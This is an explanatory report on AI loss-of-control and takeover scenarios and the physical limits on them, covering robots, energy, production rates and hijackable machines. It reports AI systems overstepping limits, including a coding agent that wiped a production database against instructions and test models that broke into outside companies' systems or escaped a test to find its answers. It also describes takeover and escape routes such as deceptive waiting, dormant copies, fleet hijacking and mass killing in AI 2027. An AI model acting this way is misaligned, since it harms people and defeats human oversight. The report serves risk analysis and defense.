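# Physical limits on what AI systems could do in loss-of-control and catastrophe scenarios

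## What does losing control of an AI system mean, and why would physical limits matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does things people need intelligence to do, such as writing, planning or recognizing objects in pictures. The worry that people might one day lose control of it is about as old as the computer. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) traces it to the computing pioneers Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener. In many accounts of how this could end badly, drones attack people, robots take over people's work, and factories build more robots. But real machines run out of power, drop things, wear out and take time to build. Some people who study AI risk think these limits protect humanity, while others think they would only delay a catastrophe.

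### What counts as loss of control

Bengio and colleagues write about general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, like the models behind chatbots. In a loss of control, such systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The wording in the previous edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), was "no clear path to regaining control". Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, pointed out that the older wording left unclear whether a situation counts if regaining control is possible but extremely costly. The newer wording includes such situations.

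Many ordinary AI failures fall short of loss of control. Stix and colleagues mention an AI coding system that wiped an entire production database after its users had told it to change nothing. Stix and colleagues class the episode as a "deviation" because, despite the harm, the users had no difficulty regaining control.

Bengio and colleagues write that an actual loss of control would require three things: AI systems able to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a setting that gives them the access and opportunity to do harm. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some find human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

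People could also lose control gradually, without anyone seizing it, by relying on AI for more and more decisions until they can no longer take them back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even small, steady advances in AI could weaken human influence over the economy, culture and the state. Physical limits matter most when an AI system acts against people who are trying to stop it. They matter much less in this gradual case, because people would keep powering, repairing and building the machines themselves.

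Engineers use "loss of control" in a different sense. Stix and colleagues found that in aviation it can mean that an aircraft leaves its intended flight path, in the car industry that a car leaves the driver's intended course, and in nuclear power that a chain reaction runs away, as at Chernobyl. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies this tradition to AI. It treats a machine and the people around it as one control structure, and control fails when the whole structure leaves its safe bounds, which can happen even if every part works as designed. A delivery drone that loses its radio link and flies into a wall has therefore suffered a loss of control in the engineer's sense, although no AI has escaped human control.

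Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that people who write about loss of control rarely define control. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, with enough capacity, including physical power, to deal with obstacles. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupts the food supply. The definition is much broader than the one in the *International AI Safety Report* and would count many everyday failures as loss of control. The loop is still useful because a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that pursues its own course outside anyone's control, would need one too. Such a system might be very good at sensing and deciding but unable to intervene.

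### Takeover, catastrophe and extinction

People can lose control of an AI system without it ruling over anyone. This would happen if copies of a model were running on rented servers in a dozen countries and nobody could track them all down. AI takeover is a far larger event, in which AI systems gain lasting power over humanity, whether or not people die. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, describes it as AI systems seizing power in a way that disempowers humans.

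A catastrophe is defined by the damage done, whatever the cause. Stix and colleagues take their standard for a global catastrophe from US law, which covers events that "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale". Loss of control of an AI system could cause damage on that scale, but so could a person using an AI system that obeys perfectly.

Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, of which only 12 had enough detail to estimate the economic damage. The estimates ranged from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. Four of the 12 scenarios ended in human extinction, and the other eight were disasters that people could eventually contain, such as a pandemic or a failure of vital infrastructure. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that the economic damage from extinction is unusually easy to estimate, so selecting scenarios this way may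 have favored extinction, and the result shouldn't be read as a one-in-three chance of it.

Extinction means that no living human remains, and it is much harder to bring about than catastrophe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes it from two other permanent outcomes: a collapse from which civilization can never rebuild, and a world in which people survive, and perhaps prosper, but have lost all real say over the future. Human populations are scattered and differ in how much infrastructure they need, so a process that wrecks global institutions would need some further mechanism to reach every survivor.

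Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, from an organization that works on AI safety, goes the same way: a takeover would probably kill a large fraction of people, but literal extinction seems unlikely. Redwood Research offers this as speculation, and low-effort speculation at that. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adds that even where control is impossible to regain, the result could be a grim or diminished future with people still in it. (Stix and colleagues reserve the label "strict loss of control" for extinction and outcomes of that order, so the two vocabularies don't quite match.)

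These outcomes put very different demands on machinery. To stay out of control, an AI system needs chips, electricity and a hiding place for as long as people are looking for it. To take over, it needs to coerce or replace the people who run things, and to keep doing so for years. To kill everyone, it would have to reach every person. To keep running afterwards, it would have to be a self-sufficient AI, with machinery that could maintain and multiply itself without humans. Evidence that robots are clumsy or that drones have short flights therefore counts against some of these outcomes far more than others.

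### How software reaches the physical world

An AI model is a computer program that takes in data, does a very large amount of arithmetic and produces more data, such as a paragraph, an image, code or a command. The arithmetic happens on specialized chips, most of them in data centers, which are buildings full of networked computers that use a lot of electricity. A model cannot move physical objects on its own.

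An AI system can affect the world beyond its chips in three ways. It can send a signal to an actuator, any device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, valve, arm or rotor. It can send commands over a network to other computers, some of which run machinery. Engineers call a machine or plant that runs on networked software a cyber-physical system, and modern cars and waterworks are examples. It can also produce words that lead a person to do something.

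Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objections that "AI is just software" and that "AI has no body" by arguing that a model with no tools can still have large effects if people act on what it produces. They also caution that experiments in which language models call other programs demonstrate particular kinds of tool use under test conditions, and don't establish that a model could reliably operate critical infrastructure. How much a system can do depends on its connections and on what its owners allow, which Bengio and colleagues call access and permissions.

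Most of the machines relevant to these physical limits are of a few types. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and moves in response. A humanoid robot has arms and a roughly human shape so that it can work in places made for people. A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. An unmanned ground vehicle (UGV) is a wheeled or tracked robot that carries loads, people or weapons with no driver on board. Many of these machines still depend on teleoperation, in which a person steers them from a distance.

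By late 2026 the strongest AI systems often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They were much less capable at physical work. In February of that year, Bengio and colleagues still listed useful robot work, including household chores, among the things most experts agreed general-purpose AI could not do.

### The off switch and the missing hands

A common objection is that software has no hands, so people can switch it off. This argument has a lot of merit. Gruetzemacher lists five kinds of infrastructure that an advanced AI system would need to survive and operate: data centers, networks, robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He holds that it would need all five to function on a global scale. All five are large, physical and in known places, and people currently build, guard and repair them. An AI system that turned against those people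 would therefore put its own operation at risk.

Others think an AI system could act in the physical world without a body of its own. If it had money, it could pay people, who might never learn who employed them. It could take over machines that already have motors and a network connection. Given enough time and one or two factories, it could have new machines made. People who hold this view also doubt that an AI could be reliably switched off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that switching an AI off works only if people notice the danger in time, know which computers to stop, and can stop them without causing something worse. Copies may be running in many data centers under many governments. Hospitals, banks or power companies may have come to rely on the system, leaving its owners with the legal right to shut it down but no workable way to do without it.

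For the most severe incidents, Gruetzemacher contemplates shutting down power and production, and accepting catastrophic harm to bystanders to avoid something worse. He also notes that an AI system might survive locally with only some of the five kinds of infrastructure, and that an adversarial system might leave dormant copies on scattered devices that could restart when the power came back.

Both reactions are reasonable, and the disagreement between them is largely about time. People who trust the off switch assume that someone will use it while the AI still depends on humans. People who worry that an AI could hire people or hijack machines assume that it will get past that stage before anyone acts. Physical limits affect how much time there is. If a hostile system would need twenty years to build a workforce of machines, people would have many chances to notice and respond. They would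 have few if it needed only six months, or could make do with machines and people already available.

### Four kinds of physical limit

Energy comes first because everything that moves uses it. A battery-powered machine's endurance, or how long it runs before it must recharge, equals the weight of its battery times the battery's specific energy (the watt-hours it stores per kilogram), divided by the power the machine draws. For example, a hypothetical robot with a 10-kilogram battery that stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram has 2,000 watt-hours on board. If it draws 500 watts, it stops after four hours. A bigger battery adds less endurance than this calculation suggests, because the machine has to carry it, and a drone needs extra power just to keep the added weight in the air.

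Skill and reliability determine whether the robot does anything useful in those four hours. A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time, if the errors are independent. A company can have an employee stand by to fix most of the failures, but an AI system with no people working for it can't.

Supply and repair are also limits. Machines wear out, people break them, and someone has to deliver spare parts. Attrition is the rate at which a fleet loses machines to damage or wear. A fleet that loses 2% of its remaining machines every week, with no replacements, shrinks to half its size in about eight months.

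The last limit is the speed of production, which can be measured by the doubling time, the time it takes the stock of machines to double. Ten doublings multiply a stock by about a thousand, so a million robots would become about a billion in ten years if the doubling time were one year, and in two and a half years if it were three months. Writers who think physical limits would only cause a delay tend to assume short doubling times.

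The four limits affect each other. Fast production makes up for heavy attrition, but production is slower if poorly skilled robots do the building. A machine plugged into the mains has no battery problem, but it can't go far.

### Physics, engineering and deployment

It matters a great deal what sets a limit, because that decides whether a cleverer AI could remove it.

Chemistry limits the energy that a kilogram of any given battery material can store, and no amount of intelligence can raise that limit. Gruetzemacher, drawing on work at the research organization RAND, wants to base safeguards on physical limits like this one. He argues that people needn't outsmart a superintelligent system if they rely on physical and mathematical constraints that it cannot get around. His examples include keeping physical shutdown controls for energy infrastructure in human hands, and hardware that lets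 an autonomous machine act only with cryptographic authorization. But a limit on one technology doesn't rule out other ways of doing the job, since a robot with a weak battery can swap it for a fresh one or burn fuel.

Other limits come from the current state of engineering. Robot hands are the standard example. They are much less dexterous than human hands, which show that physics allows better ones. Research can remove such limits, and AI may speed up that research, but nobody can confidently predict how long it would take because better designs still have to be tested on real hardware.

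Limits of deployment come from what people have built and switched on, including how many robots exist, where they are, and whether anyone has connected them to a network. These limits can be very tight one year and loose the next without any new discovery, because loosening them takes only orders, money and factory space. Sienicki and Sienicki make the related point that owners often widen a system's access as they come to rely on it. The restrictions in place on the first day are therefore weak evidence of later ones.

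A warehouse robot may stop after four hours because its battery is close to the limit of its chemistry, because its motors waste half the energy, or because nobody has installed enough chargers. Finding a better battery material might take decades and designing a better motor might take a few years, but more chargers could arrive next week.

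## How do writers on AI risk expect a rogue AI to act on the physical world?

Writers who expect a rogue AI to do great harm describe five main ways it could act on the physical world. It could get people to act for it, or seize existing machines such as robots and drones. Governments and companies could hand it factories and armies. It could also build robots that build more robots, or invent very small machines that copy themselves. Each route depends on a different physical assumption, and most detailed accounts combine several routes.

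Acting through people would require the least technology, since people can already do physical work. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist who writes about AI risk, has argued that AI systems could accomplish a lot by recruiting humans. The AI would have to find enough people and keep them working by paying them, threatening them or hiding who they were working for. The work could seem ordinary to the people doing it. For example, when a police computer shows an arrest warrant, an officer usually makes the arrest without asking who entered it.

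To seize machines, an AI would need network access to them, and the machines would have to be useful without their usual operators. Researchers at RAND have studied this case for robots. An AI that seized every delivery drone in a city could fly them for perhaps half an hour before their batteries ran out.

### Everyone dies in the same second

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the most extreme account. He has warned for about two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and he set out his reasons in *AGI Ruin* (2022). AGI (artificial general intelligence) is an AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can.

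Yudkowsky thinks a powerful enough mind with even a modest channel to the outside world, such as an internet connection, would easily gain overwhelming abilities that don't depend on human infrastructure. His usual example is nanotechnology, or machines built at the scale of molecules. In his scenario, the AI gets online, has commercial laboratories supply the ingredients, and pays or persuades someone who doesn't know they are dealing with an AI to combine them into a first tiny factory. That factory builds better machines, which copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air, spread around the planet, hide in people's bodies and kill on a timer, with no warning that would let anyone resist. He writes that losing to such a system looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dying "within the same second".

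Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound. He thinks physics allows at least what studies of nanotechnology describe, and that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in every field, would do at least that well. Finding a flaw in this plan therefore wouldn't change his mind, because he would expect a smarter opponent to find another.

Most of the physical limits don't apply in this account, because microscopic machines that run on sunlight need no batteries, spare parts or mechanics. The remaining problem is designing them. Yudkowsky has to assume that such machines are possible and that an AI could get them right with very little trial and error. In support, he cites AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that surpassed everything humans knew about the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. He also says that critics used to doubt whether even a superintelligence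 could work out how proteins fold, and that they have gone quieter since AlphaFold 2, another DeepMind program, did much of it.

The protein example is a good answer to those critics, but it doesn't fully support his conclusion. Go has exact rules, so a computer can play millions of practice games. AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring. Nobody has comparable data on self-copying molecular machines, so an AI would have to rely on theory or run experiments, and experiments take time and can attract attention.

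Yudkowsky also argues that humanity has to get a dangerous AI's goals right on the first try, since a failure would leave nobody to try again. An AI plotting against humanity would face some of the same pressure, because people might shut it down if they noticed a failed first attempt.

### What would happen to the AI afterwards?

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, published a reply to Yudkowsky's scenario, arguing that if everyone suddenly died, the AI would lose the people who keep its power and computers going and would probably stop running too. The chips that AI runs on last about five to seven years, and only a few companies at each step of the supply chain can help make new ones. Much of the knowledge in these companies is tacit, meaning that workers have it but nobody has written it down.

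An AI might be able to work out how to run its own supply chain, but it couldn't be confident without practice. People would notice practice such as running a chip factory much more easily than they would notice the AI lying about its goals. AI Impacts concludes that an AI that killed everyone before it had mastered its supply chain would risk destroying itself too.

AI Impacts acknowledges that the argument applies only to an AI that cares about the distant future. An AI that didn't care could still kill people, though it would have less reason to seek power. One reader commented that the post overstates the AI's difficulties because its author never tries to solve them from the AI's side. That seems fair. Yudkowsky's AI also becomes independent of human infrastructure before it kills anyone, so the argument is a stronger objection to scenarios in which an AI kills everyone by ordinary means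 without first securing its own electricity supply.

### Living off human industry

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, also answer readers' questions online. In *Wouldn’t AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, they argue that the intuition that humans need a civilization may not carry over to AI. It takes decades to raise and train a person, but a company can copy a trained AI onto as many computers as it has. They estimate that around 200,000 copies of OpenAI's GPT-5 were running at any given time in August 2025. They don't put much weight on comparing these copies to a population, because they doubt that one copy will ever be much like one person.

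Yudkowsky and Soares guess that an AI could "piggyback on human infrastructure" until it developed something better. It would run on existing computers and take control of existing industrial machines. It would then use existing robots to build better robot factories, or existing laboratories to make its own biotechnology, until it was completely self-sufficient. They add that humans built a technological civilization after starting out naked on the savannah, while a superintelligence would start with everything humans have already built.

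This story is more plausible than sudden death from nanotechnology, because the AI can depend on people for years to keep the power on. Its weak point is the existing robots. Most industrial robots weld, lift or move things in places that engineers have carefully arranged around them, and no group of them can build a factory without human help. An AI that controlled all of them would still need people, either deceived or willing, to install, load and fix them, so the plan also depends on the AI acting through people. The savannah comparison is weak too, because early humans could feed themselves, heal and have children from the start, and they still took many thousands of years to build a factory.

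### AI 2027

An AI wouldn't have to seize anything if people gave it what it needed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes this happening in a detailed scenario about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. In one of its two endings, a committee votes to slow down and humans keep control, while in the other the race continues and nearly everyone dies.

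In the race ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain starts using a vastly capable system called Agent-5 in November 2027. Agent-5 secretly wants power and could plausibly attempt a coup straight away, but people could probably still shut it down, and they have the lead in physical capabilities, including nuclear weapons. Agent-5 therefore makes itself useful and waits. A delay of a few years matters little to it because it is thinking about the resources of the whole galaxy. Physical limits are why it cooperates for about two and a half years.

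In the scenario AI 2027, Agent-5 persuades the American military in 2028 that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same argument in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones with regulations waived and production planned by an AI. Investors put in trillions of dollars. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for high wages and build the factories, following detailed instructions that the AI gives them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity is used to build more capacity. By the end of the year the zones are making a million robots a month.

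The two AIs then arrange a fake peace and merge into a single system. In late 2029 people realize they are obsolete. A few still trade with the robot economy, for example by collecting old equipment for scrap, while everyone else lives on a generous income or works a job that is no longer needed. By early 2030 the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. In mid-2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons, and drones hunt down the survivors.

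In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, people stop being needed in late 2029, about two years after what they describe as probably the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of controlling their future. The robots still depend on human workers during those two years, but this doesn't help the humans because nobody with the power to stop the work wants to.

Kokotajlo and colleagues based their production figures on several comparisons. In the Second World War, countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks, and they assume that a million superintelligences could manage a similar conversion about five times faster. The economy today doubles roughly every twenty years, and in their scenario it grows about thirty times faster, which implies doubling every seven or eight months. They also calculate that Tesla's Shanghai factory, which probably weighs well under a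 million tons, makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. They reason that if a factory can produce more than its own weight in a year, a fully robotic economy could perhaps reproduce itself in less than a year.

The car comparison leaves out the other factories that make a car factory's steel, batteries and electronics. Cars are also easier to make in bulk than the machines that make them. Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge how uncertain their estimate is, and compare it to asking the inventors of the steam engine how fast a modern car factory would be. They also think the real rate could be far higher, since some plants and insects double in weeks.

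The story's growth figures also seem too low for the robot economy to spread as far into the ocean as it does by early 2030. If output started at a million robots a month at the end of 2028, the zones would make roughly 20 million more robots by early 2030 if output doubled every year, and nearly 30 million if it doubled every seven or eight months. For comparison, the world's vehicle makers build about 90 million vehicles a year. The robot economy would include much more than robots, but it would probably still have to grow a good deal faster than the stated doubling times to spread that far by then.

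The scenario's dates are for one fast path. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a later post from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, puts the start of rapid AI self-improvement between two and ten years away.

Giving an AI control of machines can also help a human seize power. Coups usually need willing soldiers, but Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if AI-controlled drones and robots became stronger than the human army, whoever controlled the AI would hold power. One remedy they suggest is to train military AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and to test that they do.

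### Robots without nanotechnology

Many people find both nanotechnology and superintelligence hard to believe in, and a scenario that needs both sounds even less likely. Some writers who worry about AI therefore argue that killing everyone requires robots but not nanotechnology. Even if AI never became vastly smarter than people and molecular machines never worked, they argue, an AI could gain control of one country, perhaps from behind a human figurehead. It could then have robots build more robots, and attack the rest of the world only when it no longer needed people.

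On this view, an AI that killed everyone could keep running only if it had robotic infrastructure that works without humans. Without robots, an AI could still rule people by giving them orders. It could also kill everyone, but it would stop running soon afterwards.

The AI's job would be much harder without nanotechnology, though. Nanotechnology would be hidden and quick, and might supply its own power and computing. An ordinary robot industry would be huge and visible while it was still vulnerable, and other countries could bomb the few data centers it relied on. Chip factories would be the hardest part to build. One rough guess is that the whole infrastructure would take about a year, but that looks very optimistic because experienced companies usually take several years to build a single advanced chip factory.

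A rogue AI might not need secrecy. If robots were cheap and useful, companies would buy them and help improve them, and the robot part of the economy could outgrow the human part without a coup or a war scare. It could then outbid people for land, security and political influence. This seems to me the most realistic robot scenario, though it is also the slowest and gives people the most chances to change their minds.

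### How far official reports go

Reports written for governments are much less specific about machinery. Bengio and colleagues list seven capabilities relevant to loss of control, none of which is a physical skill. The list, which they call non-exhaustive, includes deception, persuasion, situational awareness (using information about its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and the ability to make copies of itself. Their examples of an AI's access to the world are internet connections, cloud computing, software tools and conversations with people. They mention machinery mainly when discussing where people might use AI, such as in energy grids.

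Loss of control as they define it doesn't require any physical skill, but the list doesn't cover how an AI would then cause human extinction.

Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research focus on what people give an AI. They call the resources and opportunities an AI has for affecting the world "affordances". A robot arm would count, although their own examples are things like email, cloud accounts and the ability to run code. For each affordance, they recommend asking whether the task really needs it, working out every action it would make possible, and allowing for a future AI that manipulates its users into granting more. They treat permissions separately, since an AI might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read it. The same approach would work for machinery, so that a maintenance AI could read a factory robot's sensors but not move its arm.

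Stix and colleagues single out critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes settings, and they would rule out some uses entirely, such as direct control of nuclear weapons. They don't expect such restrictions to last, because owners have strong reasons to give AI systems more access. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI has, or could get, everything it needs to cause a loss of control. The special economic zones in *AI 2027* are an extreme example of this widening access.

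AI companies also publish safety frameworks, which set ability thresholds that trigger extra precautions. Stix and colleagues found thresholds for AI research and deceptive behavior, and they mention none for robotics. One of Anthropic's thresholds, as of 2025, was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher, which by definition is done through a computer. Stix and colleagues weren't compiling a complete list, so a company could have a robotics threshold they didn't mention. If none does, the frameworks could still trigger precautions before an AI reached the robot stage, since nearly all these scenarios start with great ability at software. They would be less useful for noticing when robots no longer needed people.

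### Would it all happen slowly?

The best-known general case against these scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the effects of AI depend on how people use it, and that people adopt it slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They looked at about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as assessing criminal risk, and found that most rely on decades-old statistical methods. They also cite a hospital tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's checks but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals.

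Narayanan and Kapoor's most relevant example for robots is the self-driving car. AlphaZero needed only hours to master its games because it could practice against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and better data, but this took more than two decades because every round had to be safe enough for real roads. They also think the focus should be on power, which they define as "the ability to modify one's environment", rather than intelligence, and an AI could be very intelligent without having much power.

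AI Futures Project replies that the most aggressive users, rather than cautious hospitals, determine how fast AI is adopted. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, often without official approval from their hospitals. It expects AI companies, governments and armed forces to matter most, and notes that the Pentagon signed $800 million in contracts with four AI companies in mid-2025, more than a year earlier than in *AI 2027*. It also points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades spent on self-driving cars may show only that current AI learns inefficiently.

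I find this convincing about software but much less so about factories. A doctor can start using a chatbot without telling anyone, but nobody can install a robot production line that way. AI Futures Project acknowledges that industry has more barriers, especially to building robots and refitting factories, and thinks AI can help overcome them with ideas and paperwork. The teenager isn't an ideal example either, having already spent about sixteen years learning to see and move. *AI as Normal Technology* is more convincing as a forecast of slow progress than as reassurance, because an AI as patient as Agent-5 could wait.

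The table shows what each route needs and who describes it.

| Route | What it needs physically | Who describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Using people | Enough people who keep working, whether they know about the AI or not | Karnofsky; part of the story in *AGI Ruin* and in Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Seizing existing machines | Networked machines that do useful work without their usual operators, plus power and repairs | Yudkowsky and Soares; RAND researchers, for robots |
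| Being given factories and armies | Owners who hand over control, and human workers until robots can replace them | Kokotajlo and colleagues |
| Building robots | Robots that can make robots, factories and chips, with enough energy and raw materials | Kokotajlo and colleagues; Yudkowsky and Soares |
| Inventing tiny self-copying machines | A design that physics allows and that works after very little testing | *AGI Ruin* |

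## Could an AI seize the robots and drones that already exist, and how could it be stopped?

An AI that hijacked existing robots wouldn't have to build its own. Millions of robots already clean floors, weld cars, drive on public roads and carry parcels through the air, and many connect to the internet. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, by Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues at RAND (2025), explains to American policymakers how an attacker might turn these robots against people.

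Vermeer and colleagues compare robots to arms and legs, and AI to a brain that might control them. Robots of the same model usually run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably a flaw in all of them. Someone who hijacked 100,000 robots today would struggle to do anything complicated with them, because nobody can steer that many machines. An AGI might be able to both find the flaw and steer the robots. It could also give each robot a goal and let it work out the details.

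Vermeer and colleagues warn that the most capable robots could be "one software update or hack away" from joining what they call a robot insurgency. With a software update, a manufacturer can often change the behavior of every robot it has sold. Someone who took over its update system, or could give orders to the company, wouldn't need to break into a single robot. This is one reason they worry about Chinese companies' strong position in humanoid robots.

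Most of the attackers in the paper are people, such as an individual who might use a hijacked robot to stalk or extort somebody, or an organized group that might run a terror campaign. In its scenarios, only a hostile state or a rogue AGI attacks on the largest scale. The main example is a coordinated attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, which would put about a million people at risk and disrupt a third of US container shipping capacity. Vermeer and colleagues add that if robots had taken over much of the repair work by then, there might be too few trained people to fix the damage.

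### Why a hacked humanoid is worse than a hacked vacuum cleaner

Vermeer and colleagues are most concerned about robots that combine mobility, dexterous hands and enough onboard computing to run an AGI. Mobility and hands would let a hijacked robot go to different places and do things there, such as open a door, pick up a tool or load a truck. Onboard computing would let it continue a complicated task after losing its connection to whoever hijacked it.

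A robot vacuum cleaner can move across a floor but can't climb stairs or pick anything up. A factory arm can be strong and precise but is usually bolted down. A humanoid robot that worked as well as its makers hope could move around, climb stairs and pick things up, so a hijacker could use it for almost anything a person could do in the same building.

These abilities are also the reason people want humanoid robots. Vermeer and colleagues call robot capabilities "impact multipliers" because they increase both a robot's usefulness and the harm it could do. A general-purpose robot is therefore riskier than a specialized one with equally good security.

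Robot vacuums could still be useful for spying, since many have cameras and store maps of people's homes. Vermeer and colleagues would allow them in most homes and offices but ban them from military command centers and the Oval Office, where the labor they save isn't worth the risk of espionage.

### Flaws in real robots

The scenario assumes that attackers can get into robots, and there's a lot of evidence that they can. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) reports that the G1, a humanoid made by the Chinese company Unitree, had some sophisticated protections but also critical flaws that could let an attacker use it to leak data or attack other computers. In August 2026, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published a way for a stranger within wireless range to take full control of a G1. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that a hijacked G1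 could pass the attack to the next one within range, though Laflamme tried this with only two robots in one room. Unitree has since released an update that reportedly fixes the problem.

In the closest real case to RAND's scenario, a researcher found that credentials taken from one Shark vacuum could be used to command others. He tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. He then watched part of SharkNinja's network for a day and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers. About 674,000 of those devices responded in the way he associated with the command feature. The company fixed the flaw in July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used it.

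Other machines have similar problems. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), from a company that sells robot security, describes a robotic lawn mower whose safety limits and virtual boundary an attacker could override, a weakness that affected at least 267 of the mowers. Spain's cybersecurity agency published three serious flaws in a robot dog used by armed forces. One flaw could stop the real operator from regaining control, and Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in December 2026 that none of the three had a known fix.

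Researchers have studied vehicles for longer. *Not an Accident* (2026) reviews demonstrated attacks on the internal networks, remote connections, positioning and cameras of self-driving cars. It also mentions ransomware (malicious software that locks a system until the owner pays) for industrial robots as an example of a software attack that can make a machine physically unsafe.

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of such flaws in December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that 255 of the database's records concern robots. An attacker could exploit 167 of these over a network, without logging in and without the owner doing anything. The group judged that 81 could have serious physical effects. About half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of the flaws in AI software. The figures cover only flaws that researchers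 have found and published, so they don't show what share of all robots is vulnerable.

Many published flaws also have little to do with movement. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) describes an AI agent that found 38 flaws in a robotic lawn mower, a window-cleaning robot and a powered exoskeleton (a frame that helps its wearer walk). Some of the most severe flaws in the exoskeleton exposed databases and customer emails. Another involved the motors, but the evidence for it came from analyzing the code, not from a working demonstration.

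How easily the agent found the flaws is more worrying. It started with only each product's name and access to the robot, according to IOActive (2026), a security company whose researcher worked on the project. IOActive thinks hacking robots required specialized knowledge in 2017 and no longer does.

One of the best objections to the hijacking scenario is that robots come from many manufacturers and run different software. The security news site SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot* (2026) notes that nobody has confirmed whether the flaws Laflamme found affect Unitree's other models. A human team might take months to find a separate way into each model, but an AI could work on all of them at once.

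Different robots could also come to share weaknesses. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) points out that companies often build the AI in new robots on general models trained on internet data. If someone plants a hidden flaw in that data, robots from several manufacturers could inherit it, and those manufacturers often can't inspect all of the data.

### Has an AI done this yet?

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its Claude models had broken into outside companies' computer systems during four security tests, after a setup mistake connected them to the internet. The models got into accounts and databases, and one uploaded malicious software to a public code library. BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped a test that summer and broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find the test's answers.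 None of the published accounts mentions a physical machine.

The Anthropic cases are still relevant to robots because of how the models reasoned. They had been told they were in a simulation. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that this was true despite strong evidence that it was on the real internet. In later reruns, it stopped only when Anthropic gave it unambiguous evidence. A model that made the same mistake while connected to a crane or a car might move it without believing anyone could get hurt. However, hijacking a fleet would take far more organization than these cases involved. Each run used a single copy of Claude, and Anthropic found no attempt to coordinate with other copies.

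AI models have moved a real robot in a laboratory. The consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton built a small imitation factory in Virginia, with a motor, a robot arm and other industrial equipment, and had two leading AI models attack it. InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) reports that the models met their goals in all eight scenarios. In one, they found the arm and moved it within minutes. In another, they got from the outer edge of the network to the industrial controls in just over 16 minutes.

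The tests show that current models have many of the skills needed to do this, but not that an AI would do it on its own. Human operators told the models which parts of the network to work on and had to approve every break-in and every physical action. Some defenses worked. One controller initially rejected a stop command, and in one test a local-control setting prevented the models from starting a motor remotely. In other cases the models looked for ways around the defenses.

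Attackers outside the laboratory have had less success. Between December 2025 and February 2026, somebody used Claude and OpenAI's models to break into the office computers of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos* says the attackers seemed to have no experience with industrial systems, and the AI helped them find the utility's controls and look for a way in. According to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*, the attempt to reach the controls failed, and the security firm Dragos found no sign that anyone had reached the equipment.

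Cyberattacks with physical effects are rare. TechTarget's *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes* cites a count by Waterfall Security Solutions of 57 worldwide in 2025. One reason is that breaking into a plant's computers doesn't tell an attacker how the plant works. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) describes an intruder who ruined an Israeli food producer's refrigeration system, which took most of a week to rebuild. The commands were easy to send, but knowing which ones would destroy the machinery took knowledge that most attackers don't have.

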